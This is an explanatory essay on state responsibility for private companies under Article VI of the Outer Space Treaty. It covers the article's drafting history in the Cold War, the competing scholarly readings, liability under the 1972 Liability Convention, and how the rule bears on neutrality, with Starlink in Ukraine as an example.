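# State Responsibility for Private Actors under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

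## What does Article VI say, and how does it differ from ordinary state responsibility?

The Outer Space Treaty is the founding agreement of international space law. It lets every state explore and use outer space freely, forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, and bans nuclear weapons from orbit. States began signing it in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force that October. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* records that Latvia and Malaysia have since joined, in May and October 2025. The 118 parties include all the major spacefaring nations.

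Article VI is the treaty's rule on private companies. As most lawyers read it, a state is responsible to other states for what its companies do in space, just as it is for what its own space agency does, and it must license and supervise those companies. In most other fields, a government is not responsible for what a company does merely because the company is based in its country. Article VI covers more flights every year. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, reports in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) that a rocket lifted off every 36 hours in 2024 and every 28 hours in 2025, and that commercial providers now account for 70% of launches. Governments face a similar question about who is responsible to other countries for what private artificial intelligence companies do.

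### The three sentences

Article VI is a single paragraph of three sentences, reprinted in full in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Under the first sentence, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. International responsibility is a state's duty to answer to other states for a breach of international law. A non-governmental entity is any private body, including a company, a university or an amateur radio club.

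The same sentence makes states responsible for "assuring" that national activities conform to the treaty. This clause is needed because the treaty's other rules bind states, and a company cannot join the treaty. In Article IV, for example, "States Parties" promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The clause also brings in law from outside the treaty, since Article III subjects space activities to international law, including the UN Charter. Stefan-Michael Wedenig, in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, quotes Judge Manfred Lachs's view that the purpose of Article VI is to ensure that any space activity, "no matter by whom conducted", follows the relevant rules of international law.

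The next sentence covers only private activity, which "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Authorization is the state's permission, usually a license with conditions. *Responsibility in Space Law*, a set of short notes by Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar for the International Institute of Space Law, describes those conditions as technical, financial or administrative. Continuing supervision is the state's oversight of the activity for as long as it lasts. A communications satellite may operate for fifteen years, and a government that checked it carefully before launch but then stopped supervising it would not meet this requirement. The text has no exception for small or harmless missions, so a student satellite the size of a shoebox needs authorization just as a space station does.

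Mosteshar counts three separate obligations in these two sentences: to ensure that national activities conform to the treaty, to authorize and supervise private ones, and to bear international responsibility. A state can breach one without breaching another. If a company flies without a license and harms no one, its government has failed to authorize the flight, even though the flight itself may not have broken any rule.

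The last sentence of Article VI covers international organizations, such as the European Space Agency. Both the organization and those of its member states that are parties to the treaty are responsible for complying with it, so governments cannot avoid their obligations by acting through a joint body. Article VI refers to an "international organization", while Article XIII refers to "international intergovernmental organizations", a difference Nelson considers accidental. A more practical problem is that organizations are supposed to bear responsibility under a treaty they cannot sign, because Article XIV opens it only to states. Intersputnik, a satellite communications organization with 24 member governments, told a UN subcommittee on space law in 2026 that it had become the first intergovernmental organization to accept the obligation to comply with the treaty. For the others, compliance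 has to depend mainly on the responsibility of their member states.

### The ordinary rule

The standard statement of the general law of state responsibility is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of them in December 2001, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their settled practice.

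Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct legally counts as the state's own. The conduct of state organs, such as ministries, courts, the army and the police, always counts, even when a police officer exceeds orders. So does the conduct of bodies that exercise public authority under the law, such as a private firm that runs a prison. The conduct of other private people and companies generally counts only if they act on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopts their conduct as its own. A few narrower cases, including one for rebel movements, complete the list. In its commentary, the International Law Commission calls the rules "cumulative" but "also limitative".

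A state is therefore not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company has its nationality. The International Law Commission observed that the law could, in theory, attribute to a state the conduct of every person and corporation linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organization, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

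A government can still be at fault over a private act, however. The International Law Commission gives the example of a 1923 attack in which gunmen on Greek territory killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini and several other members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations put legal questions to a committee of jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has "neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. The killing itself was not an act of Greece, so Greece could be responsible only for what its own officials had failed to do or, as a speaker in an earlier debate of the International Law Commission put it, for "the failure of its organs to act".

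This is the idea behind due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by others. A state breaches this duty by failing to take enough care, and harm alone does not prove a breach. International courts have since decided case by case how much care is enough.

States can agree to stricter rules. The Commission's attribution rules apply "in the absence of a specific undertaking or guarantee". Lawyers call such an undertaking a *lex specialis*, a special rule that displaces the general one. Wedenig regards Article VI as an express departure of this kind.

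### A factory and a satellite

Suppose smoke from a privately owned factory kills crops in a neighboring country. The factory is not a state organ, holds no public power and follows no government orders, so the smoke is not the state's act. The neighbor has to show that the government itself failed in some way, such as by setting no emission limits, never sending an inspector or ignoring years of complaints. If the government took every reasonable measure and the owner secretly bypassed the filters, the state has breached no obligation, even though the crops were destroyed.

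Suppose a company repeatedly steers its licensed satellite, without warning, into the path of another country's weather satellite. Assume this breaches Article IX of the treaty, which requires states to conduct their space activities with "due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". Assume also that the regulator did its job well, studying the application, setting sensible conditions and tracking the satellite, but that the company deceived it. Under the ordinary rule, the government would have the same defense as the government in the factory example.

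Article VI appears to remove that defense. If the company's operation is a national activity, the state is directly responsible for it, and Wedenig concludes that no separate inquiry into attribution is necessary. Mosteshar likewise describes the "assimilation of actions by private persons to the State" as not normally a feature of international law. On this reading, the regulator's good work might ease the diplomatic dispute, but it would not defeat the legal claim. Some scholars disagree and read the article's opening sentence as covering only activities already attributable to the state under the general rules, which would make the satellite case much more like the factory case.

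Even on that narrower reading, Article VI differs from the general duty of care because it requires a specific method of control, authorization. The general duty lets a government choose how to restrain a smoky factory, for example through permits, taxes, inspections or the threat of lawsuits. Under Article VI, a government that lets a company operate in space without authorization has broken the treaty even if nothing goes wrong.

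The setting is different too. A state must keep a factory on its territory from harming the neighbors because it controls that territory. No state has territory in orbit, because Article II rules out claims of sovereignty there. Article VIII partly makes up for this by letting the state of registry, meaning the launching state that has entered the object in its register, keep jurisdiction and control over the object in space. At least one government therefore has the legal power to tell the operator what to do.

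On any reading, Article VI does not make every failing of a space company a wrong by its government. Mosteshar confines the state's obligation to compliance with international law, so the state is responsible only if the company's conduct breached an international rule. For example, an operator whose satellite fails early and leaves customers without a signal may have breached its contracts, but this is not a breach of the treaty.

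### Responsibility and liability

The satellite example involved a breach but, so far, no damage. Space law treats damage separately, under international liability, which is a state's duty to pay for damage. This duty can arise without a breach.

Article VII sets the basic rule on liability for damage. It binds the launching state, which may not be the state responsible under Article VI. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The 1972 Liability Convention, which elaborates on Article VII, sets two standards depending on where the damage happens. For damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable", regardless of fault. For damage in space to another state's space object, it is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom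 it is responsible". The Convention does not define those persons, but where the operator is a company, Article VI is the natural place to look for the answer.

Suppose a spent rocket stage from a lawful and carefully supervised launch drops through the roof of a house abroad. Nobody has breached anything, yet the launching state owes compensation. Suppose, the other way round, that the weather satellite dodges every time and comes to no harm. On the assumptions above there has been a breach of Article IX, and so international responsibility. There may well be nothing to pay under the Convention, which defines damage as loss of life, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. (Whether the fuel spent on dodging would count as lost property is arguable.)

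The remedies also differ. Liability requires enough money to restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. A breach of international law calls for reparation, which Hobe notes can be an apology as well as a payment. Unlike Article VI, the Convention has its own procedure, though a fairly weak one. The injured state normally has one year to present a claim through diplomatic channels. If talks fail, either side can call for a three-member Claims Commission, whose award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

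The 2001 Articles rest on the same distinction. They cover only wrongful conduct, and the International Law Commission notes that a state may owe compensation for a lawful act, such as taking private property for a public purpose, and incurs responsibility if it fails to pay. The owner of the ruined roof therefore starts with a claim based on liability alone, but if the launching state refuses to compensate, it commits a breach and becomes responsible too. Under the Convention, a breach can also affect liability. A launching state can ordinarily reduce its absolute liability by proving that the claimant was grossly negligent or intended the damage, but it loses that defense if the damage came from its own activities that violated international law, including the Outer Space Treaty.

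The Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities", the phrase that fixes which activities a state is responsible for, or "appropriate State Party", the state that must authorize and supervise a private activity. It has no article of definitions like the first article of the Liability Convention, which defines "damage", "launching", "launching State" and "space object". If a company has its headquarters in one country and its owners in another, and buys its launch in a third, a government with a complaint about the company's satellite has to work out from those two undefined phrases which state to complain to.

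## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to the rule?

The wording of Article VI came out of a Cold War dispute over whether companies should be allowed to operate in space. In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed to ban them. Eighteen months later it joined the United States in supporting a UN resolution that allowed them, provided a government was responsible for what they did. In 1966 the two countries agreed to put that part of the resolution into the treaty with only small changes.

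### The Soviet ban and the American companies

The dispute began in the Legal Sub-Committee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which first met in Geneva on 28 May 1962. Its members had agreed to try to reach decisions without voting, so either superpower could hold up a text it disliked. On 6 June the Soviet delegation submitted a nine-point *Declaration of the basic principles governing the activities of States* (1962), reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962). Point 7 required that all space activities be "carried out solely and exclusively by States". Point 8 condemned spy satellites. The United States submitted proposals on the return of astronauts and on compensation for accidents, neither of which addressed whether companies could operate in space. The session ended on 20 June without agreement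 on any proposal.

In *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011), Frans von der Dunk, a space law professor at the University of Nebraska, traces the Soviet position to communist ideology. He explains that the Soviet Union opposed private activity in most of the economy, and especially in a field of such strategic importance. The proposal was also obviously aimed at American plans for privately owned communications satellites. President Kennedy had endorsed private ownership of the American part of a worldwide satellite system in July 1961, and Congress was debating a bill to that effect when the Soviet draft appeared.

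AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, had a satellite in orbit before the bill passed. On 10 July 1962, five weeks after the Soviet proposal, NASA launched Telstar 1, a communications satellite that AT&T built, owned and operated. AT&T paid NASA for the launch. Within two weeks, viewers in Europe and North America were watching live television from across the Atlantic. Point 7 of the Soviet proposal would have barred AT&T from operating the satellite.

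Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August 1962, which provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a profit-making company that the Act declared was not a government agency. Communications companies could hold up to half of its voting shares, and the public could buy the rest. But the President appointed three of its fifteen directors, the Federal Communications Commission regulated it, and NASA was to launch its satellites for a fee. Von der Dunk calls the arrangement a "government-driven monopoly system".

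Some senators still thought the company had too much freedom abroad. According to an account in the COMSAT History Project, the draft bill let Comsat arrange international cooperation itself, while the State Department received information and gave advice. This worried Senator Albert Gore and several others, who joined a filibuster that lasted for weeks. The Act as passed directed the President to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments where the national interest required it. Americans were thus arguing about how far a government should control a space company's conduct toward other countries before the United States had accepted any international duty to do so.

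### The compromise of 1963

The Soviet Union maintained its proposal after the Act passed. According to a United Nations committee report, its representative submitted a draft declaration of basic principles to the parent committee on 10 September 1962. By then, the two sides were closer on responsibility than on private enterprise. The American proposal on accidents, submitted in June, already made states liable for damage from launches without proof of fault. An American draft declaration of 8 December 1962, which *SPS International Agreements* quotes, went further and provided that a launcher would "bear international responsibility for the launching". The United States had therefore accepted considerable public responsibility for launches a year before the compromise, but it would not accept a ban on companies.

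The two delegations began talks in the spring of 1963. *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, a newspaper report, recounts that the chief Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, announced the talks and a new eleven-point draft to reporters in April. That summer, two State Department officials, Cleveland and Meeker, urged Secretary of State Dean Rusk to approach the Soviets again. In their *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs*, they argued that the nuclear test ban talks in Moscow and the Soviet Union's break with China had improved the chances of a deal on space law. They also feared that the Austrian chairman of the UN committee would otherwise propose compromises that did not suit the United States. Rusk agreed. The memorandum does not mention private companies, but the paper attached to it, parts of which ended up in the final declaration, may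 have.

On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the declaration as Resolution 1962 (XVIII). Here 1962 is a serial number, not a year, and the Roman numeral stands for the Assembly's eighteenth session, as the catalogue record of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1964) confirms. Von der Dunk's chapter misprints the number as 1962 (VIII), which would place the resolution in the 1953 session, four years before the first satellite.

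Principle 5 of the declaration contains all three sentences of what became Article VI, in almost the same words. One difference is that the declaration, as reprinted by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, requires "the State concerned" to authorize and supervise private activities. Von der Dunk sums up the exchange as "private activity but public responsibility". The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a ban on the condition that some state was responsible for whoever was active in space. The United States and its allies accepted that companies would have no separate standing and would operate under a state's responsibility.

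Although von der Dunk wrote long after the event, the drafts support this account. Kolosov (1997), in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, lists three Soviet proposals missing from the 1963 declaration: the rule that only states could act in space, a ban on satellite reconnaissance, and a ban on using space for war propaganda. The declaration's preamble does, however, recall a 1947 resolution condemning such propaganda and considers it applicable to space. The compromise on companies was therefore part of a wider settlement, and the ban on spy satellites was surely the larger obstacle for Washington.

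### From resolution to treaty

A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states as a treaty does. The two governments moved toward a treaty because both seemed likely to land people on the Moon soon. President Johnson proposed one on 7 May 1966, the Soviet foreign minister followed on 30 May, and both countries submitted drafts in mid-June. Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel, and Daniel Arons, a lawyer in the same office, date both drafts to 16 June in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967), while Kolosov dates the American draft to 17 June.

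The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. It had no counterpart to Article VI, which is not very surprising, since no company was preparing to go to the Moon. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and its Article VI drew on Principle 5. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations preferred the broader scope, and the United States agreed to it early in the Geneva session that opened on 12 July. The Soviet text was then the natural starting point for a rule on companies, and the treaty's Article VI came almost word for word from it.

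Dembling and Arons report one American change to the first two sentences of Article VI. The Soviet draft referred to "nongovernmental bodies corporate", and the American delegate wanted "nongovernmental entities" because "corporate" did not describe the group adequately. The Soviet delegate accepted, and debate on those sentences ended. The Americans were restoring language agreed in 1963, when Principle 5 used "non-governmental entities", though Dembling and Arons do not mention this. The difference may have been only a matter of translation, but the change had some practical value because "bodies corporate" could have left out an unincorporated club or a private individual.

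The delegates disagreed more over the sentence on international organizations. Britain proposed that an organization could declare its acceptance of the treaty, after which most of the provisions would apply to it as they would to a state. The Soviet delegation would not exempt organizations from responsibility or treat them as equal to states, and it refused to change the sentence. The delegates dealt with part of the problem separately, in Article XIII.

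The phrase for the supervising state also changed later. The United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) reproduces the version of Article VI that the working group accepted on 1 August, which still required supervision by "the State concerned". The final treaty has "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The phrase therefore changed between August and 19 December, when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, possibly in the revised draft that, according to Kolosov, the Soviet Union submitted on 4 October. Dembling and Arons go through the negotiation article by article but do not mention the change, and their summary of Article VI still uses the old wording.

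Part of this was probably tidying, since "that State" also became "that State Party" in what became Article VIII. But tidying does not explain why "concerned" became "appropriate". Several states can be concerned in a satellite, whereas "the appropriate State Party" suggests that only one is correct. Neither the August text nor the account by Dembling and Arons shows that the negotiators intended that difference.

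### What each side gained

Article VI let the Soviet Union complain to the United States government if an American company broke the treaty. Under the ordinary rule of state responsibility, the United States could have replied that the company had acted on its own. Nelson, in Völkerrechtsblog, quotes two Soviet lawyers, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, who wrote in *International Space Law* that whether a country let private companies into space was "its internal affair", but that international cooperation should develop between states and not "between states and private businessmen".

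The United States gained legal room for companies such as AT&T and Comsat. The Soviet Union had wanted private satellites banned, and it conceded this point. A Soviet speaker was apparently still asking for a ban after the Luna 9 probe reached the Moon in February 1966. A memorandum released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, records the speaker's view that only state authorities should act in space. Nelson, drawing on the legal scholar Charles Stotler, gives the Soviet concession too little weight in describing the usual reading of Article VI, under which the United States answers for every American space company, as a posthumous Soviet victory.

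### Why agreement was cheap

The rule required almost nothing new from the Soviet Union, which had no private space companies, so every Soviet mission was already an act of the state. The burden of supervising companies fell on the United States and, potentially, its allies.

The rule also placed little burden on the United States. AT&T and Comsat were practically the only American companies with a direct stake in operating satellites, and federal agencies already regulated them. Dembling and Arons call Comsat "the obvious example" of a company covered by the second sentence of Article VI, since federal agencies authorized and regulated it under existing statutes. Washington also had a simpler way to control private satellites, which could reach orbit only if a government agreed to launch them, because no company had an orbital rocket. A refusal by NASA or the Air Force would have stopped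 an American project as effectively as denying it a license.

Few other governments had to think hard about the burden the rule would place on them. When the General Assembly adopted Principle 5, only the United States and the Soviet Union had put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. France did so in 1965, and no other country had joined them by the time the treaty opened for signature. Many other countries had no space companies, which made a duty to supervise them easier to accept. These conditions may not hold for a newer technology such as AI.

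American senators seem to have worried more about Article I, under which space exploration is to benefit all countries, than about Article VI. During the ratification hearings in the spring of 1967, J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked whether Article I would force the United States to share its communications satellites. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, assured them that it stated general goals and that sharing particular satellites would need separate agreements. The Foreign Relations Committee wrote in its report that the United States remained free to decide how to share the benefits of its space activities.

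Dembling and Arons saw that Article VI could become more demanding. They thought nobody would doubt the need for government control at the "present stage", but noted that the treaty would still forbid unregulated private activity once private activity became commonplace. They read it as requiring at least some licensing and enforced compliance with government rules. The United States thus accepted a permanent restriction when it had almost no effect on American business.

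### Did the rule come before the industry?

Private satellites existed before governments agreed to the rule in Article VI. California radio amateurs built OSCAR 1, a small radio beacon that the US Air Force carried into orbit in December 1961, and AT&T was operating Telstar 17 months before the General Assembly adopted Principle 5. People often describe Article VI as older than the private space industry, which is true only of private launches, which began in the 1980s, and of the licensing statutes that later regulated them.

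Commercial satellite communications had moved beyond experiments by the time the treaty took shape. Comsat was incorporated in February 1963, and in April 1965 NASA launched Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite in a high orbit that kept it above the Atlantic. Comsat managed it for Intelsat, an international consortium. When the Legal Sub-Committee discussed what "use" meant in the treaty, the French delegate in Geneva cited telecommunications as an existing use of space.

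The governments therefore had real companies in mind, but these companies depended on government rockets and mostly did one kind of business. An American company also naturally turned to American regulators. Delegates so had little practical reason to settle what made an activity "national", or which government was responsible for a company with ties to several.

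## Is a state responsible for what its companies do in space, or only for overseeing them?

Most space lawyers accept the traditional reading of Article VI, under which a company's breach of the treaty is also its government's breach, however careful the government was. A few defend a narrower reading, under which "national activities" are only those that general international law already treats as the state's own, such as a mission that a contractor flies on government orders. On this reading, the state's only duty for other company activities in space is to authorize and supervise them. No international court has decided between the two readings.

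### The wording

The traditional reading, that states are directly responsible for private conduct in space, comes mainly from Bin Cheng, a London professor of air and space law. *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) reconstructs his argument. Article VI makes states responsible "for national activities" and also "for assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. Duties to assure or ensure something are common in treaties and normally require only due diligence. Cheng therefore concluded that responsibility for the activities themselves must go beyond due diligence.

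Cheng also relied on the words "whether such activities are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". If "national activities" were only the state's own activities, the article would be unnecessary, because general law already makes a state responsible for a company that acts on its instructions. This argument applies the rule against surplusage, which requires reading a text so that every part of it has an effect.

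This argument is good but not decisive. Treaties often restate existing law, and in 1967 the International Law Commission had not yet written its list of attribution rules, so a reminder that a state cannot avoid responsibility by using a contractor would have been of some use.

The main challenge to Cheng comes from Curtis Schmeichel, a diplomat who has led Canada's delegation to the UN subcommittee on space law. In a 2010 book, Schmeichel complained that writers on Article VI rarely explain their method, then worked through the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention dates from 1969 and does not apply to earlier treaties, but its rules on interpretation reflect customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers the parties' later agreements and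 practice. Article 32 allows drafting records as a supplementary aid.

Schmeichel takes "national activities" to mean "activities of the nation". Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation", which Schmeichel reads as appropriation by states. Article IX refers to activities planned by a state "or its nationals", so the drafters mentioned private persons separately when they meant to include them.

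Comparing Article VI with Articles II and IX doesn't settle much. Melissa Durkee, in *Interstitial Space Law* (2019), cites writers who believe that Article II bars companies, as well as states, from appropriating territory. Von der Dunk reports that some experts use Article IX to reach the opposite conclusion, that "national activities" are the activities of nationals. Schmeichel also argues that a treaty of basic principles is an odd place for a dramatic departure from general law. But the same treaty rules out sovereignty over the Moon and makes a state liable for damage from a private launch on its territory, so another departure would not be surprising.

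Steven Bartz, a shareholder at the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, extends the narrow reading in *In the Heavens as It Is on Earth* (2026). The phrase "national activities" appears twice in the opening sentence of Article VI but not in the sentence on authorization. Bartz infers that purely private activities need authorization and supervision, but that the state has no duty to assure that they conform to the treaty. *Reframe*, the firm's summary, acknowledges that the proposal drastically narrows state responsibility. Bartz also suggests that American federalism could help the United States supervise these "non-national activities".

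This extension is hard to accept. A government that supervises a company needs a standard to hold it to, and the treaty's own rules are the obvious one. Nelson points out that if Bartz is right, purely private missions might not have to conform to the treaty at all, and the treaty would then govern mainly military satellites and scientific missions. States would still be liable for damage, but many breaches of the treaty cause no damage.

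### Drafting history and state practice

Schmeichel found little discussion of the article's first sentence in the drafting records and inferred that nobody was planning a radical change. However, by 1966 the delegates were largely copying the text settled in 1963, and Stotler notes that Schmeichel left the dispute behind that text out of account. If Article VI only restated general law, the Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban for very little. (It did get a new duty to authorize and supervise, which counts for something on either reading.)

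The Soviet lawyers Zhukov and Kolosov thought the Soviet side had won more than a duty to oversee companies. In a passage that Nelson quotes, they wrote that responsibility for all space activities "rests entirely with the state", even where it permits private companies. There is less evidence that the American side shared this view. According to Schmeichel, NASA's Paul Dembling, who took part in the negotiations, never went so far as to call Article VI an attribution clause.

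*Democracy's Final Frontier*, a McGill University thesis by Darcey McDonald (2025), draws on a British proposal of December 1962 that states should have equal rights in space "for themselves and for their nationals", to be exercised under international law. The negotiators chose the language of state responsibility instead, which McDonald takes as a sign that they meant to link private conduct to the state. The choice shows that they wanted governments to be answerable, but possibly only for poor supervision.

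Supporters of the traditional reading also point to what states did later. The 1979 Moon Agreement repeats Article VI and then requires states to supervise non-governmental entities "under their jurisdiction". The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, but fewer than twenty states have joined. A 1982 Assembly resolution on satellite television more directly makes states responsible for broadcasting "carried out by them or under their jurisdiction". It is not binding, and not every state supported it, although von der Dunk thinks the disagreement was mostly about other parts of the text. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), von der Dunk cites a 2013 resolution on national space laws and the general practice of states as support for "direct and full responsibility".

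National licensing laws are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They show that governments accept a duty to authorize and supervise, which both readings impose. McDonald treats them as proof that states also accept attribution, and even that the rule now binds states outside the treaty. One example is Liechtenstein, which had not joined the treaty when its space law took effect in January 2024. But Liechtenstein could have passed the same law even if it accepted only the narrow reading. It would be much better evidence if a government accepted responsibility for a company's breach while insisting that its regulator had done nothing wrong.

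In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice also held that the general rules of attribution apply unless states have "clearly expressed" a different rule. Milanovic, in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law* (2020), looked for such special rules in the laws of war, the law on the use of force and European human rights law, and concluded that they are "rare and never uncontroversial". McDonald believes that Article VI meets the court's test, which is plausible, though the phrase this reading depends on has no definition.

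The traditional reading is still more persuasive, mainly because it gives the words about non-governmental entities a real effect and explains the 1963 compromise. Stotler considers both readings legally correct and would choose between them on policy grounds.

### A secret weapons test on the Moon

Nelson argues that the choice makes little difference to outcomes, and gives the example of a weapons test on the Moon, which Article IV forbids. A government might license a company to land a prospecting robot there. The robot might then fire a prototype gun hidden in its drill, and another country's orbiter might photograph the result.

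On the traditional reading, the company's weapon test on the Moon counts as the state's own act, because the company was carrying on a national activity. The other country needs to prove only that the test took place. The state must stop the tests, give assurances against a repeat if the circumstances call for them, and make reparation, probably by apologizing, since there was no physical damage.

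On the narrow reading, the company acted for itself and the state has tested nothing. The company has not breached Article IV either, because the treaty binds only states. The case then depends on what the regulator did. If it never checked on the robot after launch, it failed to supervise, and the state is responsible for that failure. If it knew about the gun and licensed the mission anyway, Nelson argues that it broke the treaty, because a state cannot lawfully authorize what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. (It is harder to see why on Bartz's version, where private missions need not conform to the treaty.)

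Nelson adds that authorizing or supervising the mission could itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state. This seems doubtful for a secret test, because the government licensed the company to prospect but did not control the robot or instruct the company to fire a gun.

The two readings lead to different results when the regulator did its job but the company forged the inspection papers and the data from the surface. The state is responsible under the traditional reading, but not under the narrow one, provided it acts once it learns of the test. Nelson suggests that a state that fails to detect such a test may well be responsible under both readings, but this assumes that supervision must always succeed. If supervision is a duty of due diligence, a state can miss a well-hidden gun without breaching that duty.

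Some writers would excuse a state that took care, without adopting the whole narrow reading. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, Pedrazzi argues that a state can always escape responsibility by showing that it met its duties and that the activity was beyond its control. The entry describes automatic attribution as the prevailing view. McDonald accepts attribution but argues that a state cannot be responsible for what it could not have prevented. McDonald's example is Swarm Technologies, an American company that launched four tiny satellites from India after the US communications regulator had refused permission. McDonald concludes that the United States did everything possible and would not have been responsible for a breach by Swarm.

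This defense is hard to reconcile with attribution. Impossibility may excuse a government from a duty to prevent an act, but attribution makes that act the government's own, as when a police officer exceeds orders. If the defense succeeds whenever a regulator has tried hard enough, the traditional reading is very close to ordinary due diligence.

The choice of reading also affects what a complaining state must prove, which matters even if deception is rare. Photographs of the test would be enough under the traditional reading. The narrow reading requires evidence of what the regulator knew and did, and most of that evidence is in the accused government's files.

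### Can companies make space law?

Attribution may also give companies a part in making the law. Customary law and treaty interpretation both draw on what states do. Durkee argues that if a company's conduct in space counts as its government's conduct, it can also count as that government's practice, and calls this "attributed lawmaking".

A government can endorse a company's view of the law, reject it or stay silent. Endorsement and rejection are ordinary state practice. Under Durkee's theory, if a company openly acts on the rule it prefers and the responsible government does nothing, the government implicitly accepts the rule. Lawyers can then work out the rule's content from what the company did and claimed.

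Durkee's test case is mining. Article II forbids national appropriation of the Moon, but the treaty does not specify whether a company may sell ice or metal that it digs up there. In 2017 Bretton Alexander of the rocket company Blue Origin told a House subcommittee that companies could own what they extracted without owning the Moon, and that the government should promote this interpretation abroad. Moon Express told Congress that it would bring lunar samples home for commercial as well as scientific use. It aimed to do this as early as 2020 but did not succeed. Durkee claims only that the argument would become stronger as companies began to dig, not that such plans had settled the law.

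Governments, however, also took positions on mining themselves. A 2015 American statute gave citizens rights over the space resources they obtain, Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and Russia accused the United States of disrespect for international law. These are all acts of states, so they count as state practice even without Durkee's theory.

The theory also faces a legal objection. In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that the conduct of private actors is not practice that creates customary law. Durkee argues that a similar statement by the Commission about treaty practice applies only to conduct that is not attributable to a state. But, as McDonald acknowledges, using attribution to decide who is responsible for a breach is different from using it to help decide what obligations states have. A government can be responsible for the gun on the Moon without the shot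 counting as support for a right to test weapons there. Durkee also concedes that a government may stay silent because it does not want to enforce the treaty, rather than because it agrees with the company.

If the theory is right, it raises a democratic problem. McDonald argues that international law draws its authority from the consent of states, which are supposed to represent their citizens. Companies do not represent citizens, and the treaty does not bind them directly, yet they would be shaping rules for every country. McDonald contrasts this with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, where companies have open but limited influence. They can join as members and take part in technical work, but they cannot vote. Durkee shares some of the worry, noting that custom can form without the deliberation that goes into negotiating a written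 treaty.

Durkee points out that governments can prevent this by legislating, objecting or negotiating new agreements. That is easier for a country with a large foreign ministry than for one with a handful of diplomats, who would have to keep track of what American companies tell Congress. Stotler, alarmed by the advantage of rich Western companies, finds the narrow reading more attractive. But states could refuse to treat company conduct as state practice and still answer for company breaches, which would deal with the problem with fewer drawbacks.

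### Neutral states and Starlink

In wartime, attributing a company's conduct to its home state could draw that state into the conflict. The law of neutrality protects states that stay out of a war and do not side with a belligerent. A private company can usually serve a belligerent without its home state losing that protection, because the company's conduct is not attributed to the state. Jimmy Gutzman, in *State Responsibility for Non-State Actors in Times of War* (2019), warns that Article VI removes this separation in space. A company that sells satellite services to a country at war may put its home state at risk of being treated as a belligerent.

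The danger depends on the service the company provides. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war does not require a neutral state to stop belligerents from using telegraph or radio equipment, whether companies or the state own it, so long as the state treats both sides alike. If the same rule covers satellites, attributing a company's conduct to the state would change little for ordinary communications. It would matter more for images or data that help an army choose targets.

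This problem arose in the war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in early 2022 and Ukrainian communications were close to collapse, SpaceX's satellite internet network, Starlink, kept Ukrainian forces connected. Stotler adds that Starlink's continuing service enabled targeting. In October 2022, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee that such use of commercial satellites amounted to indirect participation in the conflict, and that the satellites could become "a legitimate target for retaliation". Stotler inserts the word "State" before "participation" when quoting him, but Vorontsov's own words did not clearly accuse the United States of taking part through SpaceX.

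Whether Russia could lawfully attack a Starlink satellite depends mainly on the satellite's military use, regardless of who is responsible for the service. Attributing the service to the United States matters instead for whether the country had joined the war or given up its neutrality. Starlink is a poor test even of that question, because the United States was openly sending Ukraine weapons, a far larger departure from impartiality than an internet connection. Many lawyers also believe that strict impartiality lost much of its force after states renounced war in the 1928 Pact of Paris.

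The risk is greater for a small country that wants to stay out of a war but has licensed a company that sells satellite images to one side. On the traditional reading, the other side could treat those sales as help from the country itself. Gutzman would require more than the plain text of Article VI to count a state as a belligerent, while Stotler sees the confusion as a reason to reconsider the traditional reading altogether. Gutzman's solution is more modest, since a state can be responsible for its companies' breaches without becoming a party to every war in which they sell to one side. The small country would still have to decide what to do about the license, because it must continue to supervise the company.

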